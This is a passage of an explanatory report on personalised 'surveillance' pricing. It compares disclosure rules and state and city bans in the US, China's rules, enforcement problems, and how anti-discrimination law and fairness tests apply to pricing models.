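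Consent may also protect customers less than it seems to. Many people click "I agree" without reading the terms. Those who refuse may still pay more, because refusing can suggest that they are willing to, as in the model by Ali and colleagues.

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on personalised pricing. It consulted the public in 2025 and planned to publish a proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

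### Using older laws

In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the state's existing privacy law to question firms about personal prices. He wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels with large online businesses, asking how they used personal data to set prices. The law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, generally limits firms to using data in ways consumers would reasonably expect. Like the FTC's proposal, it depends on what shoppers expect, but it applies to the use of their data rather than to the price.

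The same law lets Californians ask a firm for the personal data it holds about them, including what it has inferred. A customer might learn that a shop had labelled her a new parent, but she would still have to work out whether the label had affected her price.

Customers have also begun to sue, as in the proposed class actions against JetBlue and Delta. New York's act gives them no right to sue for a missing notice, so they have to rely on other laws. One is the state's general ban on deceptive business practices, which lets an injured customer claim her actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. A shopper who paid $40 extra for a pram would have little reason to sue alone, so such cases usually proceed as class actions.

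### What people know and accept

Many Americans do not know that personal prices are legal. In a 2005 survey of 1,500 adults who had recently used the internet, the communication scholar Joseph Turow and colleagues found that 64% did not know that an online store may legally charge different people different prices at the same time of day. In a 2023 survey by Turow and other researchers, about two in three Americans did not know that an online store may charge people different prices depending on where they are. The questions differed, so the two results do not measure a trend, but they suggest that the public had learned little in 18 years.

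People also object to the practice when someone explains it to them. In a Dutch survey in April 2016, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius told people that web stores can adjust prices using data such as a visitor's country, so two people may see different prices at the same time. They then asked whether the law should prohibit this. On a scale from 1 to 7, 72% chose 5 or higher. Almost 80% agreed that stores should have to inform customers, and 65% worried that they would not notice when a store had adjusted a price.

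Self-interest explained little of this. People were about as opposed to a personal discount for themselves as to one for others. People with higher incomes were more accepting, even though they would usually pay more under personal prices.

In November 2016 a second survey asked 1,202 people about 15 practices. Only three were acceptable to a majority: student discounts, quantity discounts on soft drinks and supermarket discounts for customers with a loyalty card. Loyalty discounts can be personal, and shoppers rarely see what other cardholders get, so people do not object to every hidden personal price. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that choice matters, because anyone can get a card.

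A more recent poll had similar results. In September 2025 Consumer Reports surveyed 2,240 US adults, and 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge customers different prices for any reason. "Any reason" includes random tests and differences in cost as well as personal data, so the answers show a general dislike of unequal prices.

These answers are a poor guide to how people would shop. The Dutch respondents also disapproved of airlines raising fares as seats sell out and of holiday homes costing more during school holidays, though people have paid such prices for decades.

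### Whether a notice changes anything

Supporters of disclosure argue that it helps customers protect themselves. New York's attorney general argues that shoppers who see the notice can check whether they are paying a fair price and control how firms use their data, according to MediaPost's *New York AG Urges Court To Uphold Algorithmic Pricing Law*. MediaPost's *Watchdog To Court* reports EPIC's further argument that these shoppers may shop around and that the notices help the public understand the practice.

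The most direct test of whether disclosure changes what customers do is a laboratory experiment that the OECD commissioned in Ireland and Chile, published in 2021. Participants shopped online with and without notices about personal prices. The notices made them only slightly better at recognising and understanding personal pricing, and had no significant effect on what they bought. This doesn't support the state's hopes for disclosure or the retailers' fears about it. The result may depend on the particular notices, though, and a sentence in capital letters beside the price might work better.

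Other experiments suggest that the details of a notice matter. A 2020 study by Anna Priester and colleagues, which the FTC cites, found that people consider prices set for individuals using personal information less fair than prices set for broader groups. A seller that had to describe its data in detail, as the FTC wants, might therefore switch to setting prices for broader groups.

Sellers may also overestimate how angry customers would be. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite an experiment by Andreas Leibbrandt, also from 2020, in which sellers charged low-value customers more than they needed to, to avoid antagonising high-value ones, but customers did not generally reject the unequal prices.

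A notice could still change prices if it put off enough customers. Suppose personal prices earn a shop 10% more than a uniform price, the gain that ZipRecruiter measured over a price of $249. If the notice drove away more than about 9% of buyers, the shop would earn more by charging everyone the same price. When the shop goes back to $300 for every pram, the new parent who would have paid $340 saves $40, but a customer who would have paid $270 pays $30 more. The FTC overlooks this possibility when it suggests that sellers can keep the benefits of personal prices without secrecy.

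The main weakness of all these notices is that they do not show a customer whether she is paying more than other people. In New York, if the shop charges one person $270 and another $340, both see the same sentence. The table compares the rules but leaves out anything the GDPR may add.

| What the seller must disclose | New York | FTC proposal | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the price is personal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
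| The basis for the price | No | Yes | No |
| The types of data | Only as "personal data" | Yes | No |
| How the price compares with what others pay | No | No | No |

A cautious firm can make New York's notice even less useful by showing it beside every price, since the act penalises firms for omitting the notice but not for showing it unnecessarily. Shoppers who see the notice everywhere have no reason to be more suspicious of one price than of another.

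The FTC's version would help more, because a customer who learned that a shop had used her past purchases could log out and check the price again. If it fell from $340 to $300, logging in had probably cost her $40. Requiring the shop to show a comparison price would save her from having to check, but the shop would have an incentive to inflate it, as some sellers already do with the crossed-out "original" prices beside their discounts.

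## Bans on pricing by personal data

A disclosure rule lets a shop keep charging one customer $340 and another $300 for the same pram, while a ban stops this if its wording covers what the shop is doing. In its overview *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), the think tank Future of Privacy Forum counted over 100 US bills on pricing with personal data that year. Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and the city of Seattle enacted bans in 2026.

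### Three state laws

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | October 2026 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Sellers | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet; delivery services | Retailers; food-delivery services | Anyone selling groceries, except restaurants |
| Products | Food exempt from sales tax | Consumer goods, including digital ones | Food, household, beauty and pet products |
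| What it bans | Using personal data to set a higher price | Using personal data to set a price for a person or group | Using personal data to set or vary a price |
| Main exemptions | Promotions, loyalty schemes, subscriptions, consent, local costs and demand | Discounts, loyalty schemes, differences in cost or timing | Public group discounts, loyalty schemes with uniform terms, differences in cost |
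| Who can sue | Attorney general, after a 45-day warning | Attorney general | Attorney general and customers |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation, $25,000 for a repeat | Those for unfair trade practices | Triple damages for customers who sue |

Only Connecticut's law would apply to the price of the pram. Maryland's covers only food, so a supermarket there could still charge a new parent more for nappies.

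The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) uses the term "dynamic pricing" for personalised pricing, although it allows prices to change with supply. The term seems to come from an earlier draft, because the text still contains wording from that draft about prices that vary with demand within a business day.

Connecticut's ban starts on 1 July, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-130* (2026), although FPF gives the date as February 2027. Insurers are exempt, and so are lenders that rely on credit reports or other data that credit law lets them consider. Businesses outside retail, such as hotels, may still use personal data to raise an online price if they display the words "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

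New Jersey also halted new use of electronic shelf labels for a year from February 2027, while a state agency studies them. Some of these labels show everyone at the shelf the same price, but the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) also covers labels that customers see only after scanning a code, which could show each customer a different price.

### City bans and unfinished bills

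Seattle's council voted 7 to 2 in September 2026 to ban grocers from using personal data to set prices (KIRO 7, *City of Seattle votes to ban grocery retailers from using personal data*, 2026). Mayor Katie Wilson had signed the ban by 5 October (Lynch, *Seattle Mayor Wilson signs first-of-its-kind grocery pricing law*, 2026). The proposal covered large grocers, both online and in physical shops. It barred them from varying prices by data such as a customer's employment status, browsing history or conversations with chatbots (KIRO 7, *New Seattle policy aims to block retailers from using personal data*, 2026).

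New York City's council passed a wider ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. It covers businesses in general, not just grocers, both online and in shops, as Kim (2026) reported in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, welcomed the vote, and EPIC urged him to sign the bill in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. If he neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days, it becomes law.

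The council had little evidence that companies in the city were setting personal prices. It cited the Target case, in which prices depended on whether a customer was inside the store. It also cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company who said the firm's app charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Uber denies doing this.

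New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June but did not restrict digital price tags (Campbell 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by 13 November. Smalley reports that advocates fear she could weaken its language even if she signs it.

Other bills failed. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado vetoed a broad ban, HB 26-1210. California's AB 2564 would have stopped retailers from setting prices by personal data, with several exceptions. It passed both houses but lapsed without a final vote.

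### Four practices under the three laws

Suppose a large supermarket is considering whether to use its customer data to charge large households more for milk, email a coupon only to people who have stopped shopping there, base loyalty scheme members' prices on their past purchases, or vary prices by delivery address.

| Practice | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher milk price for a large household | Probably banned | Banned | Banned |
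| Coupon sent only to lapsed customers | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if the terms are secret |
| Loyalty price based on past purchases | Allowed | Allowed if the shop posts the terms | Allowed if the terms are uniform and disclosed |
| Higher price for a costlier delivery | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Higher price where residents will pay more | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Probably banned |

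All three laws target the milk price, but Maryland's wording leaves some doubt about prices set for groups. As FPF describes it, the Maryland law bars a shop from using personal data to set a higher price for "a single consumer", while the other two laws also mention groups. A Maryland shop that put 5,000 large households in one segment could argue that the price was not specific to any of them. The argument is weak, since each household would pay more because of its own data.

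The coupon is legal in Maryland because it is a promotional offer and doesn't raise anyone's price. Connecticut's law expressly allows a discount for "reengaging a lapsed customer". FPF says the shop must post such discounts publicly, but that duty appears only in the act's paragraph on general offers, group discounts and loyalty schemes. Consumer Reports has asked Connecticut to make its discount exemptions depend on public disclosure, so that everyone eligible can get the discount and shops can't secretly profile customers.

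In New Jersey, the shop would have to publish the coupon's terms and offer it to a "broadly defined group", such as teachers or veterans. The law doesn't specify whether lapsed customers count as such a group. Even if they do, publishing the offer would partly defeat its purpose, since regular customers could stay away for a few weeks to qualify.

All three laws allow loyalty prices, on different conditions. An earlier version of New Jersey's law required every member to receive "uniform pricing benefits", which would have ruled out individual coupons. After a late amendment, it requires only that members receive benefits under uniform terms and conditions, which is much easier to meet. One member could get $1 off coffee while another gets nothing, as long as the same published rule applies to both. If a shop may publish a rule as vague as "our software selects offers for you", the condition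 will achieve little.

Maryland's exemption for loyalty schemes has a different flaw. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), it covers "offering a price" to members, without requiring that the price be lower. Read literally, it would let a shop charge members more than non-members. The same wording appears in the exemption for customers who consent to provide personal data in exchange for a price.

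Delivery addresses can reveal both costs and willingness to pay. All three laws let a shop charge more when a delivery costs more. Maryland's also seems to let a shop charge more in a neighbourhood that has no rival supermarket, because it exempts price differences based on "differences in supply or demand" between places. Connecticut's exemption for location covers only differences in cost.

New Jersey's bill originally excluded location data that a shop used to assess local supply and demand, but a committee removed that exclusion in May 2026. The law still excludes location data used to fulfil an order. The ban probably applies if a shop uses a customer's address to estimate what they would pay, because that isn't part of fulfilling the order.

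The city bans also target the higher milk price. New York City's bill exempts what the council calls "legitimate and transparent" discounts, so a secret coupon might not be exempt.

### Why a surcharge can become a discount

Suppose 1,000 customers buy a carton of milk from a shop each week, and 200 of them come from large households. The shop wants those 200 to pay $4.50 and everyone else $4.00. It can do this in two ways.

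| | Surcharge | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $4.00 | $4.50 |
| Adjustment | 200 customers pay $0.50 more | 800 customers get a $0.50 coupon |
| Large households pay | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Others pay | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Weekly revenue | $4,100 | $4,100 |

If the shop applies the coupons automatically, each customer pays the same amount whether the shop uses a surcharge or a discount. Yet Maryland's law appears to ban the surcharge and allow the discount. A union official who supported Seattle's ban raised a similar concern about "fake discounts" in a statement published by the Seattle Mayor's Office.

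To close this gap, a law against "higher" prices must define the baseline. If the baseline is the list price of $4.50, nobody pays more than that, so the shop has not broken the law. If it is the price most people pay, large households pay 50 cents too much. If it is last month's price, the law would penalise a shop that raised its price because its costs had just risen.

Economists would usually compare the personal prices with the single price the shop would charge everyone without the data. If that price were $4.20, large households would be paying 30 cents more because of the data, and everyone else 20 cents less. But nobody can observe the single price while the shop is personalising, so it has to be estimated, and the choice of estimate can determine the result, as it did at ZipRecruiter.

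Connecticut's law measures discounts from a baseline that a regulator can check. A price counts as discounted only if it is "verifiably lower" than the "bona fide market price", which the seller must have advertised regularly for "a reasonably substantial period of time". A shop therefore can't raise its list price to $4.50 on Monday and measure coupon discounts from it on Tuesday. But the test depends on how long the shop advertised the price, not on how many people paid it. After advertising $4.50 for a few months, the shop could probably call $4.00 a discount even if four in five customers had always paid $4.00.

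This baseline works poorly outside retail. Ride-hailing fares change from minute to minute, so an app may have no price it has advertised for a substantial period. A personal coupon might then not count as a discount, and the act, read literally, could require the app to tell a passenger that it had raised her price when it had lowered it. A court would probably avoid that reading because the notice would be false.

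New Jersey avoids part of the problem by banning price variation in either direction, so the shop can't avoid the ban by calling its lower price a discount. But the law exempts some "bona fide" discounts, and a court would again have to decide which price the discount is measured from. The law rules out a "fictitious" price set only to allow a later reduction, but in the milk example 200 customers actually pay $4.50, so the shop could argue that the price is genuine.

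A legislature could remove the exemptions and ban all personal discounts, but the ban would also cover discounts that bring in customers who would not buy at the list price.

### Whether a ban would lower prices

Business groups in New Jersey warned that a ban could reduce discounts and raise baseline prices (Redmond, 2026, *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback*). When the governor signed the ban, they said it could jeopardise loyalty schemes (New Jersey Globe, 2026, *Sherrill signs law banning ‘surveillance pricing’ on groceries*). The State of New Jersey replied that the law does not ban loyalty schemes or discounts. The law does allow both, but it puts conditions on them, and some shops may drop a discount rather than publish its terms.

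The warning about prices holds for only some customers. If the supermarket had to charge everyone $4.20 for milk, most customers would pay 20 cents more and large households 30 cents less. The list price would fall, but the discounts would disappear. Similarly, new customers' premiums rose after the UK stopped insurers from charging loyal customers more than new ones.

Where shops compete, a ban could raise the price for almost every customer, as it would in the example of two shops at opposite ends of a street. In Pigou's example of a monopolist, a ban would help consumers as a group. A supermarket falls between these cases, and the result also depends on whether its rivals know their customers equally well. The effect of a ban on grocery prices is therefore hard to predict. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reported that experts disagreed about whether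 Seattle's ban would save shoppers money.

In the ZipRecruiter study, personalized pricing would have left employers as a group worse off, but most would have paid less than under the most profitable uniform price. Mamdani therefore overstated the harm when he said that "you only stand to lose" if companies use your personal data to decide what you pay.

Supporters of bans have reasons that don't depend on average prices. EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) argues that the practice harms privacy, exploits people when they are most vulnerable and can discriminate by race. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Smalley that shoppers used to benefit from being essentially anonymous when a shop set its prices. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said New York City's ban would spare eight million people from guessing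 whether their search history affects what they pay. She also thought firms might change their practices nationwide once one large city required it.

These benefits could justify a ban even if it raised some prices. But customers will stop guessing only if they trust shops to obey the ban, and they can't check this themselves.

### China's rule against unreasonable differences

China's rules respond to a complaint that apps charge loyal customers more than new ones, a practice known in Chinese as "using big data to kill the familiar". Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, bars companies from using automated decisions to set unreasonably different prices or other terms for different people.

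The word "unreasonably" avoids the need for a list of exemptions. A regulator could accept a discount for new customers and reject a surcharge disguised as one. But a company can't be sure in advance which prices are legal, and a regulator still needs a baseline to judge what is reasonable.

Consumer protection regulations that took effect in July 2024 are more specific. They forbid sellers from setting different prices for the same product under the same trading conditions without the customer's knowledge. This resembles a disclosure rule because it seems to allow personal prices that customers know about. A seller could also argue that new and regular customers are not buying under the same conditions.

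The best-known court case predates both rules. In July 2021 a court in Shaoxing ruled against the travel company Ctrip after Ms Hu, a top-tier member, paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room. When she checked out, she found that the hotel's own price was about 1,378 yuan. The court ordered Ctrip to pay her compensation, including three times the difference. She didn't have to prove that her personal data had raised the price, because the court based its ruling on Ctrip's promise of lower prices for members and its failure to report the room's true price.

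Chinese regulators have also used campaigns. In November 2024, the country's internet regulator and other agencies told platforms to check their own algorithms for several problems, including pricing by personal data. A company can inspect its algorithm directly, which no outside auditor can do, but regulators then rely on the company to report honestly what it finds.

### Federal law and the state bans

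Congress or a court could overturn the American bans. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't cancel a state law by itself.

The pricing bans may be less likely than most state AI laws to be overridden by federal law, because they don't depend on AI. Maryland and Connecticut define the practice by the use of personal data, so their laws would apply to an employee who read a customer's file and then set that customer's price. New Jersey's definition mentions algorithms, but its ban also covers "any other pricing strategy" based on personal data. A federal law limited to AI might leave much of these bans in place, while one on pricing or privacy could override more of them. Congress has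 already largely barred states from regulating air fares.

### Catching a shop that breaks the law

Maryland must give a shop 45 days to fix a violation, and the attorney general can't sue if it does. Suppose a chain of 50 supermarkets adds 50 cents to the weekly milk bill of 200 large households at each shop, collecting $260,000 a year. If the attorney general discovers this after a year and the chain stops within the 45 days, it pays no fine. The law doesn't specify whether fixing the violation includes refunding customers.

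New York City could fine a shop up to $1,000 for each violation, and Kim reports that each transaction counts separately, so the fines could deter more than their size suggests. A shop that gains 50 cents from a sale would lose money on average if its chance of paying the full fine for that sale were more than 1 in 2,000. But the city would have to prove each violation, and it could fine the shop less than $1,000.

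New Jersey is the first state to let customers sue over personal prices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Jersey becomes third state to curb personalized pricing* (2026). Customers there can claim triple damages, but FPF notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate their loss. In the milk example, a large household loses 50 cents compared with other customers, 30 cents compared with a uniform price of $4.20, and nothing compared with the list price. Triple damages on one carton would be $1.50, 90 cents or zero. Customers would probably have to bring such small claims together.

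In New Jersey, lawmakers also weakened the attorney general's remedies. An earlier version of the bill let the state recover the actual damage or $50,000 for each violation, whichever was greater. A committee deleted the $50,000 minimum in June 2026, leaving the state to prove the damage or persuade a court to order some other penalty.

Investigators need expertise as well as legal powers. Maryland's attorney general asked for a lawyer and a technologist to enforce the law, at a cost of about $325,000 a year. The legislature's analysts assumed a smaller expense for training and technical help, and said the office could ask for more money if it received many complaints. But few customers will complain about a price if they don't know it was based on their personal data, so the office could receive few complaints even if shops were breaking the law.

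None of the three state laws requires a shop to record why it showed a customer a particular price. New Jersey's comes closest, by requiring the operator of a loyalty scheme to hand over its disclosures about discounts and data practices within 14 days of a request from the state. An investigator could learn from those documents what the shop says it does. To find out whether large households paid more for milk because of their size, she would need the prices each customer saw, the data the shop held at the time and the version of the model it was using. A shop that regularly refits its model may no longer have that version by the time she asks.

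## Anti-discrimination law

Anti-discrimination law restricts certain reasons for treating customers differently, such as race or sex, whether or not a firm uses personal data. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, where a firm treats someone differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

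### Which prices the law covers

US federal law depends on what the firm sells.

| What the firm sells | Main federal law | Protected characteristics include | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Race, sex, age, marital status, income from public assistance | Not under the federal rule since July 2026 |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | Race, sex, disability, having children | Yes |
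| Hotel rooms, restaurant meals | Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Race, religion, national origin | Unsettled |
| Anything sold by contract | Section 1981 | Race | No |
| Most insurance | None, mainly state law | Varies by state | Varies by state |

A shop that charged Black customers $340 for a pram and white customers $300 because of their race would break section 1981, a federal law from 1866. But no general federal law stops it from charging women more than men, or older people more than younger ones.

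State laws fill some of these gaps. New York has banned the "pink tax" since 2020, as Elmachtoub and colleagues note, and California has a similar law. These laws target products marketed to one sex, such as a pink razor that costs more than a blue one. They fit less well when a shop shows a woman a higher price for the same razor.

EU law bans discrimination by race, ethnic origin and sex in the sale of goods and services. It leaves age, religion and disability largely to national law, because a 2008 proposal to add them stalled.

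### When accurate statistics are no defence

Anti-discrimination laws often forbid rational discrimination, the use of traits that correctly predict cost or demand. In the 1970s the Los Angeles water department made female employees pay almost 15% more into their pensions than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and so collect more. The statistics were correct, but in City of Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978) the US Supreme Court ruled that the department had broken employment law, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. The ruling applied to employers and did not stop insurers from using the same statistics when they sold pensions directly to the public.

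California has applied this reasoning to consumer prices. The dating app Tinder allegedly charged people under 30 $9.99 or $14.99 a month for its premium service, and older people $19.99. Allan Candelore sued under the Unruh Act, a state law that gives everyone equal access to businesses. Tinder replied that its tests had shown that younger users were "more budget constrained", and a trial judge dismissed the case.

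In *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.* (2018), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Even if older users earned more on average, some earned less than some younger users and would still pay up to twice as much. The court thought it inconceivable that the law would let a grocer charge an unemployed 31-year-old double what an employed 28-year-old paid. It accepted that firms may use price discrimination to raise profits, but not that they may base it on a personal characteristic.

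The court distinguished Tinder's prices from discounts for children and the elderly, which other laws support. It also said Tinder could offer a cheaper version with fewer features, or a discount for paying several months in advance, because customers of any age could choose these. Economists call both options second-degree price discrimination.

The court had to assume that Candelore's allegations were true, so it did not decide what Tinder had actually done. Its ruling conflicts with a 2015 decision by another California appeal court, which let a health club give a discount to people aged 18 to 29.

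The Unruh Act may do little against a more sophisticated pricing model. In Harris v. Capital Growth Investors (1991), California's Supreme Court let landlords require a minimum income and held that disparate impact alone does not violate the act. So Tinder could probably charge people according to their actual salaries, even though it can't use age to estimate those salaries. A firm might therefore try to comply by collecting more personal data.

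In Europe, a Belgian consumer association, Test-Achats, challenged an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2011) struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. Its reasoning, narrower than Manhart's, was that EU governments had already adopted equal premiums for men and women as their goal, and an exemption with no end date contradicted it.

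In 2018, Finland's equality tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused a man credit for building materials. The lender had used his sex, age, first language and place of residence to score him, but had not looked at his own income or finances. He would have passed if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000, although the lender said its statistics were sound.

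### What happened to premiums

After the Test-Achats ruling took effect, British car insurance became cheaper for men of all ages and more expensive for women under 30, according to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. This is what one would expect, because young men have more expensive crashes than young women. But premiums were falling generally, and the UK also changed its rules on injury claims in April 2013, so the size of the ruling's effect is uncertain.

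When a law requires equal prices for two groups, the new price may be close to what one group paid before. Germany had already required equal terms for men and women in state-subsidised private pensions from 2006. *Mandatory Unisex Policies And Annuity Pricing* found that most of the new contracts paid about what women's contracts had paid before, so men lost and women gained little.

Insurers had a reason to set payments this low. Suppose €100,000 had bought a man €6,000 a year for life and a woman €5,400, because she would probably collect for longer. If an insurer offered everyone €5,700, it would attract women and put off men, so it would lose money on most of its customers. Car insurance is less exposed to this problem because drivers must buy it.

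### Challenging a pricing model in court

To prove disparate treatment, a claimant must show that the firm used a protected characteristic or deliberately chose a proxy for one. Her evidence could be a list of the model's inputs or an email explaining why the firm added a variable. She does not have to show that the firm disliked anyone. Some uses of a protected characteristic are legal. For example, US lenders may use age in a statistically sound credit score, provided that it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

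A model that never received the customer's race is easier to challenge for disparate impact. The housing department, HUD, set out a three-step test for such claims in 2013. Suppose a mortgage lender's model raises the rate for borrowers who seem unlikely to compare offers, and as a result Black borrowers pay an average of $30 a month more than white borrowers with the same risk of default.

1. **The effect:** the claimant must show that the lender's practice causes the gap. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that a statistical gap alone is not enough, so she has to connect it to the part of the model that predicts who will compare offers.
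2. **The business need:** the lender must show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate interest. Predicting default would usually qualify. It is much less clear that charging people more because they have fewer alternatives would.
3. **The less discriminatory alternative:** the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same interest with a smaller effect. For example, she might show that the lender could drop this part of the model and raise every borrower's rate slightly. If this cut the gap to $5 and the lender's profit by 1%, the court would have to decide whether the alternative served the lender's interest well enough.

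Many models can predict an outcome about equally well while producing different gaps between groups, so a less discriminatory alternative will often exist. But a claimant can rarely find it without the lender's data and the means to test other models on it.

### Why deleting a trait is not enough

The simplest way for a firm to avoid disparate treatment is to delete the protected characteristic from its data. As the baby-monitor shop example showed, much of the gap between groups can remain after this deletion. The example of car insurance shows how to measure the remaining gap.

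Suppose a young woman costs an insurer £400 a year and a young man £600, and a large engine adds £50 for either. There are equal numbers of men and women. Four in five women drive cars with small engines, and four in five men drive cars with large ones.

| Annual premium | Small engine | Large engine |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, if the insurer uses sex | £400 | £450 |
| Man, if the insurer uses sex | £600 | £650 |
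| Anyone, if the insurer deletes sex | £440 | £610 |
| Anyone, after averaging out sex | £500 | £550 |

When the insurer deletes sex from its data, it charges £170 more for a large engine, although the engine adds only £50 to its costs. It charges the other £120 because drivers of large-engined cars are mostly men. A woman whose car has a large engine pays £610 instead of the £450 she would have paid if the insurer had known her sex.

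The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) let insurers keep using factors linked to sex, such as engine size, if those factors affect risk in their own right. In this example engine size does, but the premium exaggerates its effect. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) looked for this problem in a car insurer's data and found that simply leaving out sex would probably let other variables act as proxies for it among young and old drivers.

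In a 2020 law review article, Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral variable that is useful to the firm at least partly because of its link with a protected characteristic. They argue that a model will rely on such variables whenever a protected characteristic helps to predict the outcome and the permitted data can't measure the underlying cause directly.

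Talia Gillis, a law professor, calls the belief that regulators can prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs "the input fallacy". In a 2022 article with that title, she simulated lending with real mortgage applications from Boston and artificial defaults. Leaving out race did little to close the gap in predicted risk between white and minority borrowers. In an earlier paper, she and Jann Spiess left out both race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it, and a gap remained. The defaults were simulated and the applications were from around 1990, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about lenders today.

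Gillis also points out that using a protected characteristic can sometimes narrow a gap between groups. Suppose frequent changes of address predict default among white borrowers but not among Black borrowers, who move for other reasons. A model that doesn't include race will penalise everyone who moves often, while a model that includes it can avoid penalising Black borrowers for moving. But a lender that used race in this way would risk a claim for disparate treatment.

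The last row of the table shows one possible remedy. The insurer first estimates costs using sex, then charges each driver the average of the male and female premiums for the same engine. Men would still pay £30 more than women on average in the example, because more of them drive large-engined cars. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes a study that proposes this method. The researchers applied standard pricing models to a car insurer's data and found that young members of one ethnic minority would pay more than if ethnicity had no influence on prices. To correct this, an insurer would need to know its customers' ethnicity, which British insurers generally don't ask about.

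### Testing the prices instead

Gillis proposes that regulators test the prices a model produces. A regulator could run a lender's model on a set of borrowers before the lender used it, and check whether similar borrowers got similar rates and whether the model would widen existing gaps. The regulator would have to decide which borrowers count as similar and what it wants to equalise.

Suppose an insurer offers an optional policy to two equally large groups. The most that each member of Group A would pay varies evenly from zero to $100, and each costs $20 to cover. Group B's members are poorer, and the most they would pay varies evenly from zero to $80, but each costs $40 to cover. The table shows prices that would satisfy three possible definitions of fairness.

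| What the regulator equalises | Price for A / B | Insurer's margin on A / B | Share of A / B who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | $60 / $60 | $40 / $20 | 40% / 25% |
| Access | $60 / $48 | $40 / $8 | 40% / 40% |
| Margins | $48 / $68 | $28 / $28 | 52% / 15% |

An economist may consider equal margins fairest, since neither group pays more than the other relative to its costs, but they leave group B with the highest price and the fewest buyers. Equal access requires a discount for group B, which a law against different prices might forbid. No set of prices can satisfy all three definitions here unless nobody buys.

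The best definition of fairness may depend on the product. Kallus and Zhou (2021), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, distinguish concerns such as the burden of a price, envy of other people's prices and access to the product. They give vaccines and small loans as examples of products that personalized prices could help more people get. For a vaccine, which also protects other people, equal access seems more important than equal prices.

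Equal errors are a standard test of fairness in machine learning, but equalising a model's errors can leave consumers worse off. In the simple market that Elmachtoub and colleagues analysed, there were two ways to pass the test, one that helped consumers and one that hurt them. If the firm chose between them at random, a small step towards equal errors made consumers worse off on average. A regulator that required equal errors would not know which result it would get.

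In Strack and Yang's model, a firm that must offer two groups the same range of prices pairs customers in one group with customers in the other, so it has to know each customer's group. To avoid disparate impact, the firm would treat individuals differently by group. Two people who would pay the same amount and cost the same to serve can get different prices because they belong to different groups.

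The stricter version, which also equalises purchases, helps the group that is willing to pay more. Strack and Yang point out that people may be willing to pay more because they have worse alternatives, rather than because they are richer. The rule could therefore help a minority with few shops or lenders nearby.

All these tests require the regulator to know or guess who belongs to each group. US law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. The rule was meant to prevent disparate treatment, but it also makes disparate impact harder to find.

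### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. According to the order, this liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ. This is an overstatement, because under the three-step test a claimant must show what caused the difference, and the firm can then justify its practice. The order can't change the statutes Congress passed, but it directed agencies to review their own rules.

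The change has gone furthest in credit. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, from its rule on equal credit, according to the agency's *12 CFR Part 1002*. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says the test had been in the rule since 1977. The new rule, which took effect on 21 July, still forbids lenders to use a proxy in order to disadvantage a protected group. But a lender that fits a model only to predict default has no such purpose, so the federal rule no longer covers the kind of discrimination that models are most likely to produce.

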